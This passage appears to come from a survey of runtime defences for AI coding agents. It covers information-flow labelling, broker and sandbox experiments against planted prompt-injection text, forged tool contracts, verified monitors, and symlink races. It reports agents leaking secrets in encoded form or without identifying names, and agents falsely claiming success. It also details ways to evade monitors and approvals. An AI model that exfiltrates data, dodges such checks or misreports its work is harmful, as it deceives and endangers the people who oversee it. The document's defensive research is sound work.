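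In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised field, effect or invocation got past CXI, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the model's output was unreadable and 61 because the effect was not authorised. In the remaining 35, the action ran but did not solve the task. CXI also had no observed failures in the protected part of a 720-episode AgentDojo run, in which agents safely completed 199 episodes across six test conditions. Of 20 constructed attacks, CXI rejected all 20, while a simpler check on where arguments came from rejected 12.

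These checks depend on careful policies. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and an audit produced 18 findings, nine of them high-severity, including missing limits on where a release could be used. CXI, as he describes it, also controls only what untrusted text can cause, not where secrets may go. If a policy treats the body of the test report as inert data, none of the three checks tests whether it contains the password.

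PACE, Li and colleagues' design, addresses both halves. It keeps a graph of which data has flowed into which operations, as far as it can tell from the tools' declared inputs and outputs. Before each call, a path check looks for a route from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect and works out how to cut it, usually by blocking the call. A separate effect check compares what the call would do with an authorisation derived from the user's request. This authorisation limits the purpose, resource, arguments and budget.

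The graph can follow data through a tool's internal computation if the tool declares everything it reads, writes and returns. It cannot follow the data when a tool has undeclared effects or when a model rewrites a value as a new string. To catch some rewritten secrets, PACE also searches each call for known secrets in a fixed set of encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses secrets that an agent paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces.

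In tests on eight benchmarks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks worked 48% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% to 8.1% with PACE, while the agents' task completion rate dropped by at most 2.9 percentage points. In a small search for new attacks that adapted to the defence, attacks succeeded against none of 30 targets with PACE and 21 of 30 without it.

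These results are for a looser configuration than the one the proofs cover. The tested version of PACE can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, but this removes the guarantee of separation from protected data. Used alone on a subset of AgentDojo, the path check stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, and the agents completed 64.6% of tasks. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls. Comparing actions with the user's request thus worked better in PACE than tracking data, at least against attacks that cause an unrequested action, but an upload that the user did request is harder to handle.

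### What labels can do once hostile code mixes the data

CaMeL, CXI and PACE all need labelling code that the attacker can't reach. Santos-Grueiro trusts the host runtime and states that compromising it breaks CXI's guarantee. CaMeL's labels are in its interpreter, and PACE's graph depends on records that the host keeps. If any of this software ran inside the sandbox of a fully compromised agent, the attacker could relabel the password as public.

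A supervisor outside the sandbox can protect the labels, but it can't observe how hostile code inside uses the data. In the running example, the planted test program reads the secret file and a hundred ordinary files, then prints a report. The supervisor can't reliably determine which files contributed to the report. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes LLMbda, a system that defines how labels should pass through code an agent generates, but LLMbda also requires the code to run where the labels are enforced.

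Coarse labels still work in this situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that labels can belong to processes, file systems or whole computers as well as to single variables. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a *floating label*, which covers everything a computation has read so far. The supervisor can apply the same idea to the whole sandbox. If files f₁, …, fₙ have entered it, everything that leaves may go only to

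R(f₁) ∩ R(f₂) ∩ … ∩ R(fₙ).

The rule holds whatever the code inside does, because the supervisor only has to track which data entered the sandbox. But a single secret file blocks the upload, even after the file is deleted, because the attacker may have kept a copy in memory. The operator has to start a fresh sandbox. So for a compromised agent, using fine-grained labels mostly means deciding which data to put in which sandbox.

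### Testing the approved upload

*Where Agent Defenses Fail*, from November 2026, tests almost the same job as the running example. Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent small tasks in a repository, some of which required uploading a report to an approved service. In the attack tasks, the attacker could only plant text, which told the agent to send a secret file, change a protected file or contact an unapproved service. The agent was allowed to read the secret, so any protection had to come from controlling what it did next.

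The researchers compared five configurations. The guard checked proposed tool calls against rules, including a list of approved destinations. The sandbox had no network access and made protected files read-only. When they combined the two, they added a mediator, a broker on the host that performed any upload the guard approved. In the last configuration, the mediator also refused an upload if it contained a complete line from the secret file. The researchers judged harm by what reached their test servers and which files changed, not by the defences' own logs.

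The first experiment had 110 runs, covering seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones. The second had 300, covering 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones. Each task ran twice in each configuration.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first experiment | Ordinary runs completed, first experiment | Harmful attack runs, second experiment | Ordinary runs completed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
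| No defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and broker | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with line matching | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed an upload failed. The broker restored these uploads, but because it checked only the destination, it also delivered secrets to the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent there.

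Line matching seemed to solve the problem in the first experiment, but in the second the agent evaded it in both runs of one task by sending the secret's value without the name that came before it in the file. The planted text had not told it to do this. Line matching also kept full utility on ordinary tasks but not when an attack was present. In runs with an attack, agents completed the legitimate part of 23 of 36 with line matching and 29 with no defence, although some of these tasks counted as complete only if the agent changed a protected file.

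A 72-run follow-up tested encoded secrets, writes through misleading file names and how agents reacted to refusals. Line matching let through both attacks that encoded the secret. The study's own detector missed three other encoded leaks, which the researchers found by decoding the uploads afterwards. They also tried a form of coarse label that blocked all web requests and shell commands once the agent had asked to read the secret file by name. This stopped both encoded leaks. In the matching ordinary runs, it also refused all five web requests and all five shell commands, at least four of which only encoded a public file. Reading the secret file through a shell command did not trigger the rule, so a compromised agent could have avoided it.

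In an 80-run follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa replaced their own guard and sandbox with OpenShell and SafeAgents, a proxy that scans a model's proposed calls and refers some of them to a judge model. OpenShell alone had no harmful outcomes in 12 attack runs, but agents completed only two of four ordinary runs. With SafeAgents and a broker added, agents completed all four, and two of seven scored attack runs caused harm. In both harmful runs, the upload contained the entire secret file, encoded, and the scanner never referred it to the judge. Twelve attack runs across the configurations had no score because the judge reached its output limit. If all five unscored runs with the broker were harmful, the total for that configuration would be seven of 12.

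These experiments used one small local model, attacks that did not adapt to the defences, and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere. The leaks still show that a broker will deliver secrets if it checks only the destination. An attacker who controls the agent's code could exploit this far more reliably than planted text did here.

### What the remedies cost

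Coarse labels are the most dependable remedy, but they block useful work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of agents under strict label rules. They measured *label creep*, in which restrictive labels spread until little can leave. The loss of utility depended heavily on how the agents were connected, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 between structural features and the loss. The number of agents and the allocation of tools also mattered. An operator can therefore reduce the loss by giving each sandbox fewer tools and less data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, APPA, which continues blocked work in isolated branches.

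A less restrictive remedy is to let a job use both a secret and a way to send data out, but not in the same tool call. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate policy for each call. In one of its scenarios, a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. If the file contains an access key, the system can either hide the file during the publishing call, so the rest of the project is still published, or cut off that call's network access. In replays of three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, the prototype decided correctly in all six cases and a fixed sandbox in three. But the prototype relied on an assumed trusted source for its policies, and in practice that source would have to recognise the sensitive file. Tool developers also have to add small sandboxes to their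 code. Hiding the file during publishing is too late if hostile code kept a copy from the earlier call, so against a compromised agent the two calls need separate sandboxes.

Some jobs need both a secret and a way to send results out. The tests in the running example may need the database password, and the developer still wants the report. The operator can run the tests in a sandbox with the password and no network, and let a trusted program outside send a result in a fixed format. Singh and Srinivasa tried a strict version of this with a broker that accepted only one public message, in a few permitted forms. In 12 runs across three configurations, the broker blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After the researchers allowed for such variations, four new runs delivered both legitimate messages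 and neither secret. The main drawback is that the report can no longer contain free text, such as an explanation of why a test failed.

Human approval is the most flexible remedy, but also the one most easily weakened by repeated use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex ask before writing a file or running a command, but that researchers have paid little attention to this safeguard. Adam and colleagues point out that approval also relies on the user understanding the effect of, say, a shell command. An encoded secret is especially hard to judge because it looks much like the encoded public file that the legitimate task sends. Approval is better suited to rare actions that a person can judge and the agent can't undo. Andrew would probably have understood a prompt asking whether to cancel another member's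 reservation, provided that a trusted component, rather than the agent, wrote it.

### How much a restricted report can still leak

A fixed format reduces a leak but doesn't end it, as with Lampson's bill. An attacker who wrote the tests can choose which ones pass. Suppose there are 200 tests, and they can read a 128-bit access key that the attacker wants. The table shows the most information each kind of report can carry in its contents.

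| Permitted content of the report | Bits per upload | Uploads needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, up to 200 kB | 1,600,000 | 1 |
| Pass or fail for each test | 200 | 1 |
| Number of failed tests | 7.7 | 17 |
| Pass or fail for the whole run | 1 | 128 |

The timing of the upload can also leak information, as can whether the upload happens at all. Li and colleagues list visible refusals as a remaining channel in PACE, since an attacker who can see whether a call went through learns something from the decision. A supervisor can reduce timing leaks by sending reports on a fixed schedule, but the developer then waits longer for results.

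Data may also leave by a route other than the approved upload. An agent whose harness runs inside the sandbox needs a connection to its model's provider. CoSAI describes tests in which agents used this connection to contact outside sites through the provider's own web-search and page-retrieval features. It recommends treating every permitted channel, including the one to the model, as a possible leak. An operator can disable the search and retrieval features or send model requests through a supervisor that removes them.

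Short-lived credentials, which CoSAI also recommends, make slow leaks less useful. If the operator changes the access key after every run and the report contains only an overall pass or fail, the attacker learns one bit of each key from the report and never collects a whole one. This approach can't protect customer records or unpublished code, because the operator can't replace them. The only complete protection is to keep them out of any sandbox that can leak information to the attacker.

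## What it means for a contract to be verified

All four positions on the runtime layer rely on written rules and a program that applies them. Designers often call the result "verified", but the word can refer to six different claims, and one can be true of a system while the others are false.

| Claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Once the agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
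| The contract is signed and unaltered | A known party approved exactly this text | Whether the text is accurate or sensible | Still matters, if the signing key and the check are out of the agent's reach |
| The program conforms to the contract | The code that someone examined stays within the contract | What any other code does | No longer true of the agent, which now runs the attacker's code |
| The contract conforms to the operator's policy | The policy permits everything that the contract permits | Whether anything holds the agent to the contract | Still matters, if a monitor enforces the contract |
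| The monitor provably enforces the contract | Every request that reaches the monitor gets the right decision | Requests that bypass the monitor | Still matters, if no other route is open |
| The monitor now running is the proved one | The machine started with the right software | Attacks on the monitor after it started | Still matters, because an attacker would like to replace the monitor |
| The record of the run is authentic | Nobody has changed the entries since the monitor wrote them | Whether the entries were true and the actions harmless | Helps investigators, but prevents nothing |

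### Programs that carried their own contracts

Researchers first combined several of these claims to deal with downloaded programs. A signature could show who had made a program, but not what it would do. Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Model-Carrying Code*, proposed that producers ship each program with a model, an automaton that describes the system calls the program makes, in what order and with what arguments. Let B[A] be the set of behaviours the program A can show, B[M] the set its model describes, and B[P] the set the user's policy permits. The user wants to know that B[A] ⊆ B[P], which follows from two separate claims:

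B[A] ⊆ B[M] and B[M] ⊆ B[P].

Software can check that the model fits the policy before the program runs, because a model is much simpler than a program. Proving that a compiled program fits its model is too hard in practice, so a kernel module compares each system call with the model and stops the program if a call deviates. In tests on a PDF viewer, a chat client and a web-log analyser, the models had 125 to 283 states, checking them against a policy took less than two milliseconds, and enforcement slowed the programs by 2% to 30%.

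Sekar and colleagues enforced the model rather than the user's policy because the model is narrower. In their example, a program adds previews to image files, so the policy has to let it write to those files. An attacker who hijacks the program might delete an image, which the policy could allow but the model probably would not. An operator has the same reason to hold a hijacked agent to a contract for its current job as well as a general company policy.

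However, the kernel module has a weakness against hostile code. It finds the program's place in the model by reading the program's stack, the part of memory that records which function called which. The module cross-checks what it finds there, but an attacker running code in the program can write to that memory.

Sekar and colleagues also suggested that users could skip enforcement if they trusted a producer's signature on the model, or if the program came with a proof that it fits its model. Necula and Lee had already developed proof-carrying code, in which a kernel checks a formal proof supplied with a program and then runs the program without further checks. Neither shortcut is safe for a coding agent, because the signature or proof covers only code examined beforehand, and the agent also runs code that it writes or finds in the project during the job. Only enforcement during the run can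 keep that code within the contract.

*Security-by-Contract* (Massacci, Naliuka and Siahaan, 2007) proposed that a digital signature should bind a program to a contract as well as certify its origin. *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform* (Desmet, Joosen and colleagues) describes how this works on a mobile device. A tourist-guide application might come with a contract stating that it uses only the navigation system and the screen. A trusted third party inspects the source code and the contract, then signs a single hash of both. The device checks the contract against its owner's policy. If the contract doesn't match the policy, or the application has no contract, the device inserts a monitor into the application's code. This makes older programs usable, but the monitor runs in the same process as the code it restrains.

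These contracts can also count across runs. In one example, an application may send up to 1,000 bytes over the network, so after it has sent 950, the monitor blocks an attempt to send 55 more. The contract's author chooses whether the limit applies to one run, to all runs of the application or to the whole device. The choice would matter for slow leaks through restricted reports, because an attacker who leaks one bit per run never exceeds a limit that resets with each run.

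### Matching a contract with a policy

Checking that B[M] ⊆ B[P] means checking that the policy allows every sequence of actions the contract allows. Suppose the developer's policy forbids network requests after the agent has read the secret file, as in the two-state automaton from the discussion of contracts. The tests need the database password, so the contract lets the agent read the file at any time and make one upload. The contract can also be written as a two-state automaton. The table leaves out all other actions.

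| Automaton | State | Read the secret file | Make a network request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Ready (start) | Stay in Ready | Move to Finished |
| Contract | Finished | Stay in Finished | Not allowed |
| Policy | Clean (start) | Move to Exposed | Stay in Clean |
| Policy | Exposed | Stay in Exposed | Not allowed |

The matcher runs the contract and the policy together and tracks their states as a pair, starting with (Ready, Clean). It tries every action the contract allows and checks that the policy allows it too.

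1. From (Ready, Clean), reading the secret leads to (Ready, Exposed), and a network request leads to (Finished, Clean). The policy allows both.
2. From (Ready, Exposed), the contract allows a network request, but the policy does not. The matcher rejects the contract and reports the offending sequence: read the secret, then upload.

The developer could split the job so that the agent runs the ordinary tests, uploads their report, and only then reads the password and runs the database tests, whose results stay on the machine. In the new contract, Ready has no move for reading the secret, so the matcher can never reach (Ready, Exposed). It can reach only (Ready, Clean), (Finished, Clean) and (Finished, Exposed), and in each of these the policy allows every move the contract allows, so the new contract matches. The policy would also allow several uploads before the agent reads the secret, but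 the contract doesn't have to include everything the policy permits.

This search always finishes because there are only four possible pairs. Real contracts also contain file names and numbers, and if their conditions can be arbitrary, no algorithm can decide every case. Sekar and colleagues' matcher handles only conditions that require two values to be equal or different. When it can't settle another kind of condition, it treats that condition as possibly true, so it may report a conflict that could never happen. *ConSpec*, the language Desmet and colleagues use for contracts and policies, restricts what they can express, because matching would be undecidable in the more expressive language that inspired it.

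Matching before the run can also spare users many approval prompts. Sekar and colleagues estimate that a simple monitor would have prompted users nearly 100 times about their web-log analyser, once for each file it created. Their matcher summarised the conflicts as two directories and a few groups of files. In their experience, users give up after about three prompts and either discard the program or approve everything.

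### When a tool's contract is false

A contract can match the policy and still misdescribe the tool it came with. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, show the consequences for their earlier system, which hides dangerous tools from the model. Each tool's contract declares what the tool needs before it can run, what effects it has, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. A planner uses these declarations to find the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tool in the sequence. It withholds any high-risk tool that lacks authorisation, so even a model that obeys every planted instruction can't call that tool.

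Suppose the user wants a summary of an email. The tool that sends email doesn't help with this, so the planner never shows it to the model. An attacker then changes the tool's contract to declare that it can run immediately, carries little risk and produces the summary. The tool now looks like the shortest route to the goal, so the planner shows it and an obedient model calls it. In simulation, this attack worked on all eight high-risk tools in a registry of 100, and increasing the planner's penalty for risk did not stop it. Lowering a tool's risk label alone had no effect if the tool was not already on the route to the goal.

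Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, puts three checks between the tool registry and the planner.

- **Signed provenance.** If nobody trusted signed a contract, ContractGuard replaces it with a trusted reference copy, or drops the tool if no copy exists. This stopped the forged shortcut. It did not stop a properly signed contract from claiming that a tool could grant an authorisation it had no right to grant.
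- **Typed attestation.** ContractGuard compares the declared needs, effects, risk and authorisation with the reference copy and restores any that differ. This removed the false claim, but it could not detect a tool that had an honest contract and behaved differently when it ran.
- **Runtime effect checks.** ContractGuard compares what the tool returns with its declared effects, and discards anything undeclared before the planner can use it.

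With all three checks in place, Iyer and Babu tried 256 combinations of contract changes on each of seven tools, and none of the changes worked. (The eighth tool was legitimately available for its task.) An earlier version of ContractGuard had failed this kind of search because an attacker could keep the trusted signature and delete a tool's authorisation requirement. Tests with six commercially hosted models matched the simulation, with the forged shortcut working in every trial without ContractGuard and in none with it. Honest contracts caused no loss of performance in the simulation.

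The runtime check acts only after a tool has run, so it can't recall an email that a supposedly harmless tool has secretly sent. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this and recommend a sandbox, a trial run or human confirmation for irreversible actions. The reference copies must also be correct, because an attacker who replaced them could make ContractGuard restore false contracts. Hiding a tool works only against a hijacked model. Hostile code could search for hidden tools, so the runtime layer must also refuse calls to them.

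### A machine-checked monitor

A proof can cover all of a monitor's decisions, while tests can check only some of them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives such a proof for an agent framework, the part of a harness that turns the model's choices into actions. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about code. It represents the model as a function with no body that may return any action of the permitted type. The result therefore holds for every action that any model could request, even if the model has been hijacked.

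The method covers only *boundary-enforceable* properties. Such a property is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, where a is the action the model requests, e is the resulting event at the system's boundary, and s and s′ are the system's states before and after the step. Checking it doesn't require interpreting what the model means. "The agent reads no file outside its workspace" is boundary-enforceable, but "the report is truthful" is not. Nor is "the report reveals nothing about the secret", at least in this form, because testing it means comparing several runs.

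The proof compares the framework with a simpler abstract model that obeys the rules whatever actions it receives. It has three parts:

1. The framework and the abstract model start in corresponding states.
2. For every step the framework can take, the abstract model can take a corresponding step in response to the same action, and the two end in corresponding states again.
3. If the abstract model's step obeys its rule, the framework's step obeys its own.

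By induction, no sequence of actions can make the framework break its rules. Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimalist framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the framework reads files only in the workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python.

Language models wrote both the specification and the proof, so the specification may be empty. A model given the framework's code may describe what the code does and present that as the safety rule, and the proof will then succeed whether or not the code is safe. Moon and Varshney therefore use an *information barrier*. The model that writes the rule is given the interface and a template of the desired properties, but not the code. A later step has access to the code but can't weaken the rule. Each proof must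 then pass three checks. Its files must be valid Dafny, it must fail when the pipeline removes the supporting assumptions and arguments, and it must fail when a model inserts a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney ran the process on two example agents, with and without the barrier. All the proofs passed the gates and Dafny's final check, which took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens of model text.

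One of the specifications was nevertheless partly empty. The second agent could read documents only from an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. With the barrier, the model treated each document as a tool call, so the rule applied to it. Without the barrier, the model left the field empty because the agent had no tool calls of the expected kind. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true only because there were no tool calls, and nothing checked the documents. The three gates did not detect this. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each rule applies to something that can happen. The barrier gave the better result, but in a single example.

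The guarantee also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney exclude direct Python calls and other access to files or the network, and recommend a sandbox for these. So the proof covers a hijacked model but not hostile code running beside the framework. To use it against a fully compromised agent, an operator would have to run the verified layer outside the sandbox and block all other routes. The guarantee is also weaker when the approved tools can do more. If an approved tool runs the project's tests, the proof shows only that the agent called an approved tool, and the tests could still do harm.

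### Checking which monitor is running

A proof is about source code, so the operator still needs to know that the machine is running a program built from that code. Airlock uses remote attestation to help establish this. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. When the operator sends a random number, the hardware uses a key that the software can't read to sign both the hash and the number. The operator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the proved monitor. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. In ContractGuard, "attestation" means a signed reference copy of a contract, which does not show what code is running.

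Attestation can't detect an attacker who exploits a flaw in the monitor after it starts. It also can't show that the compiler translated the proved code correctly. Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on Dafny's verifier and compiler and on a small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the verified part. If any of these has a bug, the hash can match what the operator expects even though the proof does not describe the running program.

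### Evidence that the agent did the work

Contracts have so far listed what an agent may do. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that they should also require evidence that the agent did what it was supposed to do. The harness would accept a job as finished only if the record contained certain items of what they call *hard evidence*, which a program can check without trusting the model. A fresh run of the test suite is hard evidence, while the model's statement that the tests passed is soft. For a bug fix, they would require the change to the file, the test command, the test results, and a commit that ties these together.

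A monitor that can only refuse actions can't force an agent to upload its report, but it can refuse to mark the job as finished until the report arrives.

Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven recorded the output of tools, but only two made acceptance depend on this kind of evidence, and one of those was a benchmark. They also collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent wrongly claimed success. These cases show that the problem is real, but they are weaker evidence that the proposed checks would have solved it, because the researchers decided afterwards which check would have caught each one.

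Evidence that an agent did its job doesn't show that it did nothing else. A patch can fix a bug, pass every test and still leak data, so the researchers go too far when they argue that an agent can't produce a valid test run for such a patch.

All of this evidence comes from a record of the run, so the record has to be authentic. Ng and colleagues protect theirs with a hash chain, in which the hash of each event eᵢ also covers the hash before it:

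hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone changes an old event, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. A reader can detect the change, but only with a trustworthy copy of a later hash, because an attacker who controls the whole log can change an event and recompute every hash after it, or cut off the end. The monitor therefore has to keep sending its latest hash somewhere the attacker can't change it, as Airlock does with its outside ledger. The entries must also come from the trusted process that carries out the actions, since a compromised harness could write false entries and chain them together correctly.

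### A correct monitor with the wrong contract

A system can satisfy all six claims and still allow the harm its operator wanted to prevent if the operator wrote the wrong rule. Moon and Varshney's rule for files requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the path of the workspace. If the workspace is `/work/project`, then `/work/project-private/keys` also passes, although it is in a different folder. So does a link inside the workspace to a file elsewhere. Unless some other part of the system resolves paths before the check, the monitor will allow these reads. The proof remains valid because the monitor enforces the rule as written. Moon and Varshney list this "property-completeness gap" among the ways their approach can fail.

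A better path check would not protect the secret in the running example, because the secret file is inside the project folder. If the developer allows the whole folder and forgets to exclude that file, the monitor will correctly let the agent read the password and upload it to the approved address, and the log will contain an authentic record of both actions. The developer can look for such mistakes before the job starts by sending the monitor requests it should refuse, beginning with one to read the secret file, but this finds only the mistakes that someone thinks to test for.

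## Can a compromised agent get around the check?

A monitor can enforce its contract perfectly but on the wrong thing. The requests it receives consist of names, such as a file path, a command with its options or a web address, and a compromised agent chooses those names. The agent may also be able to run code on the same files while the monitor is deciding. Supporters of declared contracts expect a careful check on each request to work despite this. Supporters of object capabilities argue that a name is the wrong thing to check, because what it refers to can change. Supporters of enforcement outside the agent's machine add that hostile code with another way out doesn't need to send a request.

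### One file, two names

Suppose a project folder contains a symbolic link named `summary.txt`. A symbolic link is a small file that holds only the path of another file. This one points to `minutes.txt`, so a program that opens `summary.txt` gets the contents of `minutes.txt`. If a contract permits `summary.txt` and excludes `minutes.txt`, a checker that compares names will allow access to those contents under the first name and refuse it under the second.

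To fix this, the checker can follow the link first and check the path it leads to, but this works only if the link stays the same. The operating system follows the link again when it opens the file, so if another program redirects the link after the check, the operating system opens a different file from the one the checker approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists "checked once, trusted forever" among four root causes that recur across research on coding agents.

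### Janus and the trouble with filtering

Operating-system researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when web browsers passed downloaded documents and videos to separate viewer programs. A malicious document could take over a viewer and use all of the user's permissions. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) proposed allowing the viewer to do anything within its own memory and restricting only its system calls.

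Goldberg and colleagues' program, Janus, used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to pause the viewer at each sensitive call. A separate monitor process read the call's arguments, compared them with the user's rules, and had the operating system continue or abort the call. Janus refused any call that no rule allowed. It had about 2,100 lines of code and caused no significant slowdown in a document viewer or a video player. Goldberg and colleagues had run only simple checks of its security and asked outside researchers to look for flaws.

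*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes flaws that emerged as Garfinkel and others rewrote Janus over several years. Some came from misunderstanding the operating system. Janus kept its own record of each network connection's protocol, but it didn't account for a system call that could make the record wrong. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a later rewrite. Other flaws were ways around the restrictions that nobody had blocked. For example, a program that wasn't allowed to open files could still create one by crashing, because the operating system saves a crashed program's memory to disk.

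Races were harder to fix. Garfinkel describes five kinds, which differ in what changes between the check and the use:

- the target of a link;
- the position of a folder from which the program gives a relative path;
- the text of the request, if it is in memory that another process can write to;
- the current folder, if several threads of a program share it;
- the table of open files and connections, if several threads share that.

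Garfinkel also explains why three attempts to forbid link races failed. Janus could stop a program from creating links to restricted files, but the program could use links that already existed. If Janus also stopped the program from renaming links, the program could rename the folder that contained one. Refusing to open a file through a link protected only the last part of the path, and any folder earlier in the path could still be a link. He concluded that Janus could not solve the problem in general by forbidding particular system calls. He suggested a proxy that opens files on the program's behalf as one alternative.

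### Ostia opens the file itself

*Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) built a sandbox around that idea. Janus was a filter. Its monitor approved a call, and the operating system then carried out the program's own version of it. In Ostia, a small kernel module stops the program from opening files or network connections directly. The program has to send a request to a broker, which checks it, opens the file and passes back a file descriptor. The descriptor refers to the open file and not to its name, so redirecting a link afterwards has no effect. In this respect the descriptor is close to an object capability.

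Delegation removes most of the races because the attacker can't change the broker's memory, current folder or table of open files. It doesn't automatically remove races over links, because every program shares the file system that contains them. The broker still has to open each file in a way that detects a changed link, but only one trusted program has to get this right.

Garfinkel and colleagues compared Ostia with J2, the rewritten version of Janus.

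| | J2 (filtering) | Ostia (delegating) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel module | 1,400 lines | 200 lines |
| Trusted code outside the kernel | 3,000 lines | 3,200 lines |
| Programs with several threads | Not supported | Supported |
| Time to open a file (3.9 µs without a sandbox) | 20.4 µs | 31.2 µs |
| Slowdown when serving web pages, decompressing files or encoding audio | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Slowdown when building a program | 8% | 25% |

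They considered the last row a worst case that users would rarely encounter in a sandbox. Coding agents routinely build programs, so the overhead matters more now than it did then.

The comparison also shows that keeping the checker small, as Anderson requires, isn't enough to make it secure. The original Janus was small enough to read in a day, yet Garfinkel and colleagues describe it as full of security problems, many caused by its architecture. A small monitor is easier to analyse, but it will still have race conditions if it approves names and leaves the operating system to look them up again.

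### A sealed cell and a broker

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey applies the same idea to coding agents and finds five points where a name may not match the object it refers to. A file path may lead to an unexpected file, and an option may make a harmless-looking command write files or run code. A project's configuration may cause an approved version-control command to run a program. A different tool may later execute a file the agent wrote, and an approval may cover something the reviewer never saw. Coding agents make these mismatches worse because an attacker can have the agent create new aliases whenever they are useful.

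Commey's attacker controls everything inside the sandbox, knows the policy, and may have filled the project with misleading links before the agent starts. The attacker wants to read or alter protected files, run forbidden code, send data to a forbidden address, or use authority that belongs to someone else. Commey excludes escapes from the kernel's sandbox, covert channels, attacks that only stop the broker from working, and harmful requests that a reviewer approves because of a persuasive description.

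His macOS prototype, called ZTAC, puts the agent in a *cell*, a sandbox with almost nothing in it. The agent can load its own software, read its signing key, look up information such as file sizes, and connect to the broker. It can't open the project's files, use the network or start other programs. Even its calls to the language model must go through the broker. Direct access to the project would be faster, but the policy would have no record of which files the agent had read.

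The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** It verifies that the request carries the right cell's signature and isn't a copy of an earlier one.
2. **Resolve.** It works out which file, program or address the request refers to.
3. **Decide.** It applies the policy to that object.
4. **Gate.** If the policy requires approval, it holds the request for a person.
5. **Execute.** It performs the operation on the object it resolved, and on no other.
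6. **Record.** It logs the result, having logged the authorisation before it acted.

Suppose the agent in the running example asks to read `summary.txt`, which is now a link to the secret file. The broker follows the link and applies the rule for the secret file. It also notes the file's inode, the number the file system uses to identify it. To read the file, the broker starts at the project folder and opens one folder at a time, refusing to follow any link. It then compares the inode of the file it reaches with the one it noted. If an attacker has swapped a folder for a link since the check, the read fails.

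A hard link is harder to handle because it gives a file a second name with the same status as the first. The broker has no link to follow and can't determine what the other name is. ZTAC therefore asks for approval before it reads any file with more than one name, unless the agent wrote the current contents.

The default policy has 26 path rules. They require approval to read or change a likely credential or to write a file that another tool may later execute, and they forbid writing to the version-control program's own folder. If no rule matches a path inside the project, the broker allows the request. This makes ZTAC convenient for general programming, but it lacks the default refusal that makes declared contracts safe against unforeseen attacks.

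### The same rules for the programs it starts

A check on requests can't restrict test code that opens files directly. ZTAC therefore compiles the path rules into a second kernel sandbox, which applies to every program the broker starts. The test program in the running example can read the ordinary project files but not the secret one, and it has no network access. It also can't start other programs or leave one running after the request ends.

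Commey made the second sandbox stricter than the broker. A program can't ask a person for approval while it runs, so the sandbox forbids whatever the broker would hold for approval. If a rule restricts reading a file, the sandbox also stops programs from writing to it, because otherwise a program could evade the rule by renaming the file. Programs also can't rename a folder that a restrictive rule mentions, since this would move everything inside it.

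The broker and the sandbox each apply a version of the same policy, and the two versions can come to differ, so Commey tested both on 52 combinations of path and access. All the results matched what he had specified beforehand, including three cases where he intended the broker and the sandbox to differ.

### What a person has approved

An approval prompt has the same weakness as any other check if the approval covers only a name. In one of Commey's attacks, the agent asks to read a file that is a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approves. A script then redirects the link to the secret file, and the agent repeats the same request. In another, the agent prepares a spelling correction and gets permission to commit it (save it in the project's history), but adds a backdoor to the changes waiting to be saved before using the permission.

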